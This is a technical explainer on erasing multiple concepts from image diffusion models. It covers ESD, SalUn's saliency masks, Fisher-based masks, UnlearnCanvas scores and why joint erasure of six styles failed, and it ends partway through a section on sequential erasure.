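# Erasing many concepts at once from a neural network: gradient interference and limits on editable weights

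## What it means to erase a concept from a trained network

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained neural network so that it loses something it learned and keeps the rest. The idea grew out of privacy law. Under rules such as Europe's "right to be forgotten", a person can ask a company to delete their data, but a model trained on that data may still carry traces of it. Researchers have since turned to targets broader than one person's records, such as a painter's style, a class of object, nudity, or a body of dangerous knowledge. They call such a target a concept, and those who work on image generators often call removing it "concept erasure". Several methods now erase a single concept reasonably well. Erasing many has proved much harder, and there is more than one explanation for this.

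A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by at each stage of its arithmetic. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion has hundreds of millions of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Training moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction to its entry, which lowers the loss a little, and repeats this many thousands of times. Most unlearning methods adjust the weights in the same way, but with a loss that falls as the network gets worse at what it is meant to unlearn.

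*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the training data into a forget set, which the network must unlearn, and a retain set, which is everything else. The obvious way to remove the forget set's influence is to retrain the network from scratch on the retain set alone. Researchers treat that retrained network as the reference standard and judge any edit that takes less computation by how closely its result matches. Fan and colleagues could make this comparison at small scale, using an image generator for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes. When retrained without aeroplanes, the model produced unrelated images when asked for an aeroplane and still drew cars, birds, horses and trucks properly. Among the shortcuts, gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the error on the forget set, damaged the other classes, while extra training on the retain set left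 the model still able to draw aeroplanes.

Retraining a large model without the concept, which is the reference standard, is too expensive to do for every request. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 trained it on images filtered to exclude explicit material. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that this took 150,000 GPU-hours, or about seventeen years on a single GPU. According to *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), cost is still the reason most methods edit an existing model.

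Nor did the expensive filter finish the job. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests through both versions. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 from the filtered 2.0. The comparison is loose, since at this price no one can repeat the training with only the filter changed. But it does point to a weakness in the standard itself. Retraining needs a complete forget set, and for a concept no such set exists: a model picks up nudity, or an artist's manner, from a large and unknown part of its training data. (Removing single images is a different task. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) deals with that one, where the model should go on drawing whatever the deleted images depict.)

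Generative models also generalise, so deleting data may not stop the unwanted output even when all of that data can be found. For this reason, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out, "unlearning" has come to include suppressing outputs as well as removing the influence of data. In practice, researchers therefore mostly judge concept erasure by what the model produces. Ordinary outputs do not show whether a model has lost a concept or still has it but avoids producing it, a distinction central to *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025).

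### Erasing a style or an object from a diffusion model

Most of the evidence on erasing several concepts comes from text-to-image diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. During training, a program takes an image $x_0$, mixes in random noise $\epsilon$, and gives the network the noisy result $x_t$ together with the text prompt $c$ and the step number $t$ (the higher the number, the more noise). The network has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction,

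$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,c,t,\epsilon}\big[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|_2^2\,\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\epsilon_\theta$ for the network's prediction and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images, prompts, steps and draws of noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and takes away some of the predicted noise at each step until an image is left. Stable Diffusion follows the design of Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, who saved computation by running this process on a compressed code of the image. In their design the prompt enters through cross-attention, layers that link each part of the image to the words of the text.

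The effect of a prompt is easy to isolate. Run the network once with the prompt and once without; the difference between the two predictions is the direction in which the prompt moves the image. Ordinary generation exaggerates this difference to make pictures match their prompts better. Gandikota and colleagues reverse it. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), keeps a frozen copy of the original weights, $\theta^*$, and trains the edited network towards the target

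$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big],$$

where $c$ is now the concept to erase and $\eta$ sets the strength of the push. After 1,000 training steps the words "Van Gogh" drive the picture away from what they used to produce. The method needs the name of the concept and no images at all. Other methods aim for a substitute: Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, make a celebrity's name yield a generic person.

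After the Van Gogh style is erased, a model asked for a cat in that style should still draw a cat, but in some other style. A request for a dog in the style of Monet should come out as it did before. If the cat is erased instead, the model should lose the cat and keep the style. How far an erasure should reach is partly a matter of choice. When Gandikota and colleagues changed only the cross-attention weights, they removed Van Gogh's style from prompts that named him and barely affected other painters' styles. When they changed the other weights instead, aspects of his style also disappeared from images in other painters' styles. That broader erasure is too much for a copyright complaint, but it suits the removal of nudity, which can appear under prompts that never mention it.

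### Scoring an erasure

The usual scores come from *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024). The accuracy scores all depend on an image classifier, a second network that labels the images the first one generates.

Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images generated from prompts naming the erased concept in which the classifier no longer recognises it. A higher UA means more complete erasure. UA is of little use on its own, because a broken model that produces only noise would score 100%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure how many of the kept concepts the model still draws correctly. In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) covers concepts of the same kind as the erased one, such as the remaining styles after a style is erased. Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) covers concepts of the other kind, in this case objects. Many papers average IRA and CRA into a single retain accuracy.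 *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025) calls the two measures RA-I and RA-C.

*Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines UA as the proportion of images that the classifier assigns to the erased concept, so a lower score would be better. But its tables mark higher scores as better, and it reprints figures from UnlearnCanvas unchanged. The definition is almost certainly misworded, and the paper's scores have the same meaning as those in other papers.

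The accuracy scores are blind to ugliness: a smeared, garish dog is still a dog. For picture quality researchers add the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. A standard image-recognition network, Inception, turns every picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. One then takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these lists, once for a reference set of real images ($r$) and once for the generated ones ($g$), and computes

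$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

An FID of zero means that the two sets of images have the same statistics, and lower is better. Cheng and colleagues report an FID of about 61 for one method on UnlearnCanvas and about 50 for the same method on a set of everyday scenes, but values from different data sets are not comparable. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) also cautions that the measure relies on the object categories that Inception learned. Wu and colleagues measure against the unedited model's own images, so that model scores exactly zero in their tables.

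### The UnlearnCanvas benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built UnlearnCanvas because real art is a poor basis for measuring erasure. They had first tried WikiArt, a collection of paintings, but a classifier trained on it identified the right style for only 56.7% of the images from a Stable Diffusion model they had tuned on the same collection. With that classifier, a model with nothing erased would already have an unlearning accuracy (UA) of about 43%.

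Their replacement starts from 400 photographs, twenty for each of twenty objects, such as dogs, towers and sandwiches. A commercial photo service redrew each photograph in sixty fixed styles. Zhang and colleagues used fifty of the styles in their experiments and kept ten for later work. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the images, with captions naming both object and style, and trained their classifier on the same images. The classifier recognises the style in 98.8% of the tuned model's pictures, so a high UA after an edit is due to the edit.

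UnlearnCanvas is somewhat artificial. Its styles are closer to photo filters than to a painter's life work, and the model learned them in a short, late round of training, whereas it learned real artists' styles from images scattered across the web. The base model is also old and small by the standards of 2026. A method that fails on UnlearnCanvas will probably fail elsewhere, but success on it is weaker evidence that a method will work on other models and concepts.

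In the main test, each method erases one concept at a time from a fresh copy of the model, and Zhang and colleagues average the results over all fifty styles or all twenty objects. The table gives these results for four of their nine methods, as a baseline for erasing more than one concept. Besides ESD, the four are Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which computes new cross-attention weights with a formula instead of by training; Concept Ablation (CA), which makes the model respond to the concept's prompt as it would to a more generic one; and SalUn, from Fan and colleagues, which uses a saliency mask to limit which weights change.

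| Method | Style UA | Style IRA | Style CRA | Object UA | Object IRA | Object CRA | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 65.6 |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% | 182.0 |
| CA | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 46.7% | 90.1% | 82.0% | 54.2 |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 61.1 |

ESD and UCE erase styles equally well by unlearning accuracy (UA), but after UCE more than half of the object images come out wrong. CA does little harm, largely because it does not erase very much. SalUn has the best balance of the four, which is why its trouble with erasing several concepts at once has drawn attention. Zhang and colleagues conclude that methods preserve the remaining concepts in the erased concept's domain better than those in the other domain. That is true of UCE and CA, but the opposite is true of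 SalUn, and of ESD when it erases styles.

UA also doesn't measure what the model draws instead. After ESD erased an object, the classifier labelled most of the new pictures "Sea" or "Trees", because they were wavy textures without any clear object. These all count as successes. The exception was erasing "Sea" itself, where UA stayed fairly low because the pictures still looked like waves.

### Several concepts, together or in turn

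In practice, there is rarely only one concept to erase. Gandikota and colleagues tested five modern artists or series whose look Stable Diffusion was known to imitate. Several artists had already sued the model's makers, and the model also had a problem with nudity. Lee and colleagues imagine a parent asking for violent content to be removed and, soon after, an artist asking for their work to be excluded. Wu and colleagues describe takedown demands as a stream, and they test their method on a hundred celebrities, then on a hundred styles and a hundred objects or characters. For language models, the WMDP benchmark is used for removing hazardous knowledge, which includes many facts and skills.

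A list of concepts $c_1,\dots,c_n$ can be erased simultaneously or sequentially. Simultaneous unlearning uses one run, which starts from the original weights and minimises a loss that covers all the concepts. Sequential unlearning uses a separate run for each concept, and run $n$ starts from the weights produced by run $n-1$ and minimises a loss that covers only $c_n$.

The choice between simultaneous and sequential erasure affects computing time. If a new request arrives after a simultaneous run, the operator has to return to the original model and erase the entire list again, along with the new concept. If the time for a run grows in proportion to the number of concepts in it, twelve requests arriving one at a time, the length of the sequences that Lee and colleagues use, take as long as 78 single erasures, compared with 12 for the sequential route. But a sequential run edits a network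 that earlier runs have already altered, and unless someone adds a safeguard, nothing in its loss keeps the earlier concepts erased or repairs the damage from those runs.

The two settings also differ in how concepts can interfere with each other. Simultaneous erasure puts their gradients in the same training run, often in the same step, where they can conflict. In sequential erasure, the gradients are never combined in one step, though a later run can still undo an earlier one. Cheng and colleagues tested the same two methods in both settings on the same six styles, which allows a rare direct comparison.

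## How a saliency mask decides which weights may change

UCE and one version of ESD change only the cross-attention weights, which their designers picked by hand. SalUn, short for "saliency unlearning", selects individual weights by measuring how sensitive the loss on the forget set is to each one. It lets the more sensitive half change and freezes the others. The saliency mask records this choice, with a one for each weight that may change and a zero for the rest.

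Fan and colleagues borrowed the idea from saliency maps in image recognition, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. They mainly use the mask to improve random labelling, an older method that trains a network on wrong labels for the forget set. When they used random labelling alone to remove aeroplanes from their CIFAR-10 image generator, it also produced poor images of the other classes. To prevent this, they let the method change fewer weights. They cite evidence that large networks are partly modular, so one part can change without much effect on the others.

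### Building the mask

SalUn first computes the gradient of a forget loss $\ell_f$ over the whole forget set $D_f$, at the original weights $\theta^*$. For a classifier, $\ell_f$ is the cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability the network gives the correct label, averaged over the images. For a diffusion model, it is the usual noise-prediction loss $L$, computed on images of the concept with their own prompts. Both are ordinary training losses, and this step is not meant to make the network forget.

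A large negative entry matters as much as a large positive one, so SalUn takes absolute values. It then compares them with a threshold $\gamma$:

$$m=\mathbf{1}\big(\,\big|\nabla_\theta\,\ell_f(\theta;D_f)\big|_{\theta=\theta^*}\big|\ge\gamma\,\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ gives 1 for each weight that meets the condition and 0 for each that does not.

Fan and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as the median of the gradient vector. They evidently mean the median of the absolute values, because their default mask freezes half of the weights, leaving an edit budget of 50%. The median of the signed gradient would usually be close to zero, and so low a threshold would leave nearly every weight editable. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) had to cut the default budget to 5% for generators that produce an image in a single pass.

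SalUn computes the mask once and never updates it, even though the weights it was based on soon change. In ramailotech's *Step 1*, a guide to running SalUn on UnlearnCanvas, the user generates a mask for one chosen style and saves it before training begins.

### Training through the mask

The edited network has the weights

$$\theta_u=m\odot(\theta^*+\Delta\theta)+(1-m)\odot\theta^*,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry and $\Delta\theta$ is the change that training has to find. Where the mask is 0, the weight keeps its original value. In practice the program computes the gradient $g$ of the unlearning objective on a batch of examples, as in any training, and blanks out the frozen entries before it takes the step:

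$$\theta_u\leftarrow\theta_u-\lambda\,(m\odot g),$$

with $\lambda$ as the step size. The objective itself stays the same with or without a mask, as Habbati, Merlo and colleagues point out in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026).

For a classifier, that objective is random labelling plus a term for the retain set $D_r$:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f,\;y'\neq y}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta_u;x,y')\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta_u;x,y)\big].$$

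Here $\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, $y$ is the correct label of image $x$, and $y'$ is a random wrong label. The first term trains the network to label a cat as a truck or a frog. The second term keeps training it to label everything else correctly, and $\alpha$ sets how much this second term counts.

Images from a generator have no labels to scramble, so SalUn swaps prompts instead:

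$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim D_f,\;t,\,\epsilon,\;c'\neq c}\big[\|\epsilon_{\theta_u}(x_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta_u}(x_t,c,t)\|_2^2\big]+\beta\,L(\theta_u;D_r).$$

The first term pulls the network's noise prediction for the unwanted prompt $c$ towards its prediction for another prompt $c'$. To remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Fan and colleagues paired "a photo of a nude person" with "a photo of a person wearing clothes". They used the model to generate 800 images from each prompt, which served as the forget and retain sets respectively. A network could satisfy the first term completely by ignoring its prompts. The retain term, weighted by $\beta$, prevents this by training the network to still produce the right picture for every other prompt. Fan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 for the CIFAR-10 generator and 0.5 for Stable Diffusion. On CIFAR-10 the edit took 1,000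 training steps, compared with 80,000 for retraining.

### An example with six weights

Suppose a classifier has six weights, the concept to erase is "cat", and the forget set holds two photographs, A and B. The numbers below are invented.

| Weight | Original value | Gradient, photo A | Gradient, photo B | Average | Absolute value | Mask | Gradient of unlearning objective | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
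| 1 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.56 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.80 |
| 5 | −0.60 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.60 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.11 |

The median of the six absolute values is 0.3, so weights 1, 2 and 6 may change. Training then computes a new gradient, using the random-labelling objective with its retain term. With a step size of 0.1, weight 1 moves from 0.50 to 0.56, and weights 2 and 6 move by less. Weights 3, 4 and 5 keep their original values throughout training.

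Photos A and B each give weight 3 a gradient of size 0.7, so the network uses it to recognise cats. But the two gradients have opposite signs and average to zero, so SalUn freezes the weight. SalUn averages over the forget set before it takes absolute values. If it took absolute values first, weight 3 would score 0.7, the same as weight 1, and would replace weight 6 in the mask. When a forget set contains several concepts, SalUn averages across the concepts as well as across the images of each one.

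Weight 3 also has the largest gradient in the unlearning objective, at 0.8, so training would change it more than any of the other five. The mask cannot take account of this because SalUn builds it from the loss on cats with their correct labels, then trains with a different loss that uses wrong labels and the retain set. The retain set plays no part in choosing the weights. *RAZOR*, which proposes a rival way of choosing what to edit, lists this among SalUn's weaknesses and says it leads to edits that damage the rest of the model.

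Habbati and colleagues give some idea of how much the switch of loss matters. For the image classifier ResNet-18, they built one mask from the correct labels of a forgotten class and another from random labels on the same images, each covering half of the weights. The Jaccard index of the two masks, which is the number of weights in both divided by the number in either, was 0.674 on CIFAR-10 and 0.727 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. This means that about 80% and 84% of the weights in one mask were also in the other, where chance would give 50%. So roughly one in five or six of the selected weights depends on the labels. The true effect may be larger, since both masks came from the same pictures, which activate the same parts of the network whatever their labels. The comparison also leaves out the retain term and does not directly test diffusion models.

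### Results with one concept

Fan and colleagues tested SalUn on Stable Diffusion with Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, such as tench, church and garbage truck. They erased one class at a time, each from the original model. Unlearning accuracy (UA) averaged 99.82% over the ten classes, and the lowest was 98.8%, for golf balls. ESD averaged 99.40%, and Forget-Me-Not, another unlearning method, averaged 42.54%. SalUn also had the best average FID for the remaining classes, at 1.22, compared with 1.49 for ESD and 1.30 for Forget-Me-Not. On the small CIFAR-10 generator, SalUn's FID was 11.2, close to the 11.7 of a retrained model, while ESD's was 17.4. SalUn also produced the fewest images flagged by a nudity detector in every category.

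By these numbers, erasing a single class was nearly a solved problem in 2023. A year later, Zhang and colleagues tested SalUn on UnlearnCanvas and found that its UA was about thirteen points lower than on Imagenette, for both styles and objects. The two tests differ in their concepts, their classifiers and the model's training, so it is hard to say which difference explains the drop. The Imagenette test was also a weaker check on what the model retained, because Fan and colleagues reported an FID for the other classes but did not count how often the model still drew them correctly.

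The effect of random replacement is visible in the UnlearnCanvas pictures. ESD turned most erased objects into waves or trees, while SalUn turned them into eleven different objects, often with a recognisable outline and in the requested style. SalUn was also faster, taking 667 seconds per erasure compared with 6,163 for ESD, but it used 30.8 GB of memory compared with 17.8 GB.

SalUn did much worse when the target was a combination, such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh, and other dogs and other Van Gogh pictures had to be kept. Its UA fell to 42.21%. ESD still reached 91.42%, but it preserved the style with other objects in under 5% of images and the object in other styles in under 15%. SalUn preserved them in 62% and 71% of images, respectively.

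To test how much of SalUn's success comes from the mask, Fan and colleagues added it to four existing unlearning methods and used each to make a classifier forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training images. They scored the results by the average gap, the mean distance from a retrained network over four measures. Three of these are accuracy on the forgotten images, the retained images and new test images. The fourth comes from a membership inference attack, which uses a network's outputs to predict whether an image was in its training data.

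| Method | Average gap without mask | Average gap with mask |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 7.15 | 1.15 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 3.78 | 2.37 |
| Influence unlearning | 4.06 | 3.57 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.12 | 4.06 |

The mask helped every method, but only random labelling gained a lot. Nearly all of its gain came from the membership measure, where the gap fell from 24.5 points to 1.5, while the gap in accuracy on the forgotten images hardly changed. Forgetting random images is not concept erasure, but forgetting a whole CIFAR-10 class is closer to it. In that test, random labelling reached a UA of 89.3% alone and 99.9% with the mask. The comparison favours the mask a little, since Fan and colleagues tuned the number of frozen weights as well as the step size. It also can't show whether the choice of weights matters or only their number, because that requires a comparison with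 random masks.

### Soft masks

A threshold treats a weight just above the median and one just below it as opposites. Fan and colleagues also tried a version without a mask, which lets every weight change but charges for each change:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\kappa\,\|\theta-\theta^*\|_1.$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the same unlearning objective as before, and the added penalty is $\kappa$ times the total distance that the weights have moved. After each ordinary step, the program moves every weight back towards its original value by $\lambda\kappa$, or resets it to that value if it is no more than $\lambda\kappa$ away. This is called soft thresholding.

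In the six-weight example, an ordinary step without a mask would change the weights by 0.06, −0.02, −0.08, 0.03, −0.01 and 0.01. With $\lambda\kappa=0.02$, the changes shrink to 0.04, 0, −0.06, 0.01, 0 and 0. Three weights move, as under the hard mask, but it is a different set of three, and weight 3 now moves the most. The soft version has no separate mask loss, so the unlearning objective itself determines which weights move. The number of changed weights is not fixed in advance and depends on $\kappa$ and the size of the objective's gradients.

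The soft version scored worse than the hard mask. When the CIFAR-10 classifier had to forget 10% of its training images, the average gap was 2.19 with the soft version and 1.15 with the hard mask. At 50%, the gaps were 4.30 and 2.65. The membership measure again accounted for the difference. In the 50% test, the soft version was closer than the hard mask to the retrained network in its accuracy on retained and test images. Fan and colleagues suggest that unlearning benefits from a strict limit on which weights change, which the soft version may not enforce, but they did not test this separately. They also found that the penalty worked best when it started high and fell steadily during training, which is one more thing to tune. They kept the hard mask as their default.

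Tran and Le (2025), in *WSS-CL*, put the softness into the mask itself. They first train a classifier to give every label the same probability on the forget set, and then push the network's internal representation of those images away from that of the retained ones. In the second stage they multiply each weight's gradient by

$$s=|2(\sigma(g)-0.5)|,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and $g$ is the weight's gradient in the forget loss. A weight with a zero gradient gets $s=0$ and one with a huge gradient gets nearly 1. Applied to the averages in the six-weight example, the formula gives 0.34 for weight 1, 0.24 for weight 2, 0.05 for weight 4 and still exactly 0 for weight 3. A softer mask does nothing for a weight whose gradients have already cancelled.

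Tran and Le compared their method with no mask, a hard mask and the soft one:

| Test | No mask | Hard mask | Soft mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% forgotten | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% forgotten | 1.85 | 1.93 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% forgotten | 2.66 | 2.81 | 2.53 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% forgotten | 4.64 | 5.17 | 3.44 |

The soft mask has the smallest average gap in all four tests, while the hard mask does worse than no mask in three of them. Most of the differences are small, though, and the tables don't include the spread over repeated runs. Tran and Le report a gap of 2.20 for SalUn on the first test, where Fan and colleagues found 1.15. If two groups can differ by a whole point on one method, a lead of 0.01 or 0.1 means little. Only the 50% test on CIFAR-100 shows a difference larger than that. That result contradicts the idea that a strict limit is always better, but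 for a different unlearning objective.

### Masks from squared gradients

Another family of methods ranks weights by Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a network's output is to each weight. Computing it exactly is expensive, so most of them use an approximation, the average of the squared gradients over the $n$ examples in the forget set:

$$F_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \ell(\theta^*;x_j)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2.$$

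Squaring makes every gradient's contribution nonnegative, so gradients of opposite sign add up instead of cancelling. In the six-weight example, weight 1 scores 0.53, weight 3 scores 0.49 and weight 2 scores 0.26. A Fisher mask with the same edit budget would therefore unfreeze weight 3 and freeze weight 6.

This advantage depends on squaring each example's gradient separately. *MMUnlearner* (2025), a method for models that handle both pictures and text, defines saliency as the square of the gradient of the loss on a whole dataset. Taken literally, this definition ranks weights exactly as SalUn's absolute value does, so gradients from different examples can still cancel. But MMUnlearner computes the score separately for the data to forget and the data to keep, and lets a weight change only if the ratio of the two scores passes a threshold. A weight that matters a great deal for both therefore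 stays frozen, whereas SalUn would let it change.

The choice between the two rankings seems to make little difference for a single class. Habbati and colleagues compared SalUn's mask with a Fisher mask built from the top half of the weights. The Jaccard index was 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100, so about 91% and 97% of the selected weights were the same. Cancellation between pictures of one class evidently keeps few weights out of the mask. This may not hold for a forget set that mixes unlike concepts, because their pictures have less in common.

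Some methods use Fisher scores to scale weights down or to select groups of weights, rather than to mask single weights. Selective Synaptic Dampening scales down the weights it selects without further training. *From Membership-Privacy Leakage to Quantum Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes two settings for this method, one for how strict the selection is and one for how strongly the selected weights change. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) selects whole attention heads and filters in a transformer, using the Fisher approximation to estimate which would affect the loss most.

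RAZOR goes further and scores whole layers. For layer $l$, with forget gradient $g_f$, retain gradient $g_r$ and weights $\theta_l$, the score is

$$\varphi(l)=\frac{\|g_f\|^2}{\|\theta_l\|^2+\varepsilon}\,\big(1-\cos(g_f,g_r)\big)^{a},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero and $a$ sets how much the second factor counts. The fraction is large where the forget gradient is large for the size of the layer. The second factor falls to zero where the two gradients point the same way, because a step that raises the loss on the forget set would then raise it on the retain set too. RAZOR starts with the layers that score above a threshold, checks the edited model, and adds the next-best layer if the concept is still there. Its edit budget can therefore grow during the run, while SalUn's stays at the level set before training.

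## What happens when several concepts are erased, together or in turn

SalUn builds one mask per run, however many concepts the run erases. When it erased single styles on UnlearnCanvas, its average unlearning accuracy (UA) was 86%. When Cheng and colleagues had it erase six styles in one run, UA was 11%. They suggest that gradient cancellation and a fixed limit on how many weights can be edited caused this, but their experiment does not rule out several other causes.

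### Six styles in one run

The styles were Abstractionism, Byzantine, Cartoon, Cold Warm, Ukiyoe and Van Gogh. Cheng and colleagues used SalUn with an edit budget of 50% and trained it for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data, instead of their usual ten. They compared it with their own method, MiM-MU, which trains the model to treat a prompt for the erased concept as if it were blank and uses neither a mask nor a retain set.

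| Method | UA | In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) | Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 10.83% | 98.56% | 98.92% |
| MiM-MU | 98.33% | 69.44% | 92.75% |

Cheng and colleagues generate images with five random seeds. If they also combined each style with all twenty objects, they made 600 images, and SalUn kept the unwanted style out of 65 of them, or about 11%. Even the unedited model would have scored about 1%.

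With six target styles, SalUn's IRA retain score was 98.56%, almost equal to the unedited model's 98.8%. It was only 90% when SalUn erased one style at a time. Since SalUn did less damage with six targets than with one, it probably hardly changed the model's behaviour in the six-style test. The weights may still have moved a long way in directions that don't affect the pictures, but Cheng and colleagues do not report how far they moved. Nor do they give UA for each style. The average of 10.83% could mean that SalUn had a small effect on all six styles, or that it erased one style from 65% of its pictures and left the other five unchanged.

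MiM-MU showed the opposite pattern, erasing nearly everything but getting about three in ten pictures in the kept styles wrong. Its UA was higher than its 80% average on single styles, which is odd because erasing six styles is a harder task. Longer training may be part of the reason. MiM-MU trains on one image at a time, with 60 images per forgotten style, so 30 epochs take 1,800 steps for one style and 10,800 for six. The six styles may also be easier to erase than average, since MiM-MU reached 98% when it erased only Abstractionism.

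Cheng and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for SalUn's failure. First, the gradients of different styles may cancel on a weight that matters to several of them, which leaves it frozen like weight 3 in the six-weight example. Second, the mask makes the same number of weights editable for six styles as for one, although six styles probably depend on more weights, so fewer are available for each style. They call the outcome superficial erasure, but when a style still appears in nine out of ten pictures, the erasure is clearly incomplete.

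They tested neither idea. They did not measure whether the six gradients conflict, and they did not vary the size of the mask or run SalUn on the six styles without one. The comparison with MiM-MU can't settle either idea, because the two methods differ in their loss and their use of retained data as well as in the mask. It is weak evidence against the edit budget explanation, though. MiM-MU changes only the cross-attention weights and still erased all six styles, so confining an edit to part of the network does not in itself prevent erasure.

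### Other explanations for the failure

SalUn's retain term may undo the erasure as fast as it happens. In a test designed for another purpose, Cheng and colleagues erased Abstractionism with SalUn, which gave a UA of 89%, and then trained the model normally on a random selection of other UnlearnCanvas pictures. After two epochs UA was 11%, almost the same as in the six-style run. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) had already reported that fine-tuning can bring back erased concepts, and *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* reports that even fine-tuning on harmless data can do this.

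This could explain why six styles are harder to erase than one. When there is only one style to erase, every forget batch targets it, but when there are six, only about one batch in six targets any given style. The retain term acts at every step, so training on the retained pictures has about six times as long to restore each style before a forget batch targets it again.

How much the retain term can restore erased styles depends largely on what the retained pictures show. When Cheng and colleagues continued training only on objects in the plain photographic style, UA fell slightly, from 89% to 82% in eight epochs. In another of their experiments, SalUn's retain set covers the twenty objects but not the other styles. If the six-style run also used plain photographs, the retain term would have done little to restore the styles. Repeating the run without the retain term would be a simple check,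 but they do not report doing so.

Too little training could also explain SalUn's result. Lee and colleagues erased styles together with Concept Ablation (CA), which has no mask, and stopped each run once UA reached 99%. One style took 300 steps, three took 800 and six took 2,100. Erasure was also close to all-or-nothing. When they mixed the original and edited weights in varying proportions, the classifier kept recognising the concept in nearly every picture until the share of edited weights passed a certain point, where recognition dropped abruptly to zero. A run that stopped short of that point would look much like SalUn's, with hardly any erasure and almost perfect retention.

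But SalUn's run had three times its usual number of epochs. Cheng and colleagues complain that SalUn's running time grows almost in proportion to the forget set, so each style gets about as much training per epoch in a joint run as it would alone. In the CA runs, the number of steps per style rose only from 300 to 350. Too few updates could be the cause only if erasing six styles together takes far more training per style under SalUn than under CA, and something else, such as interference, would then have to explain that difference.

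SalUn's settings may simply not suit six concepts, and this is harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues chose its mask size, learning rate and unlearning strength for UnlearnCanvas by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best, but their main test erases one concept per run. Cheng and colleagues followed this implementation, and the only change they mention for six styles is longer training. Lee and colleagues did not know in advance how long a joint run would need, so they used the results to decide when to stop. The SalUn comparison would be fairer with a new search for six styles, especially over the balance between the forget and retain terms.

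The CA runs show that several concepts can be erased together. Lee and colleagues used sequences of twelve styles and twelve objects, and CA preserved far more of the model's other abilities when it erased them jointly than when it erased them one by one. CA's joint training also combines gradients from different concepts, and it still works. So if cancellation explains SalUn's result, the cause is more likely to be how SalUn builds its mask than joint training itself.

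### The same six styles in turn

Zhang and colleagues had already erased the same six styles one after another, using eight methods. After each request, they measured UA for every style erased so far and retain accuracy on the concepts not targeted for erasure. Cheng and colleagues later added MiM-MU. The table gives results for five methods, with the average UA calculated from the six separate scores.

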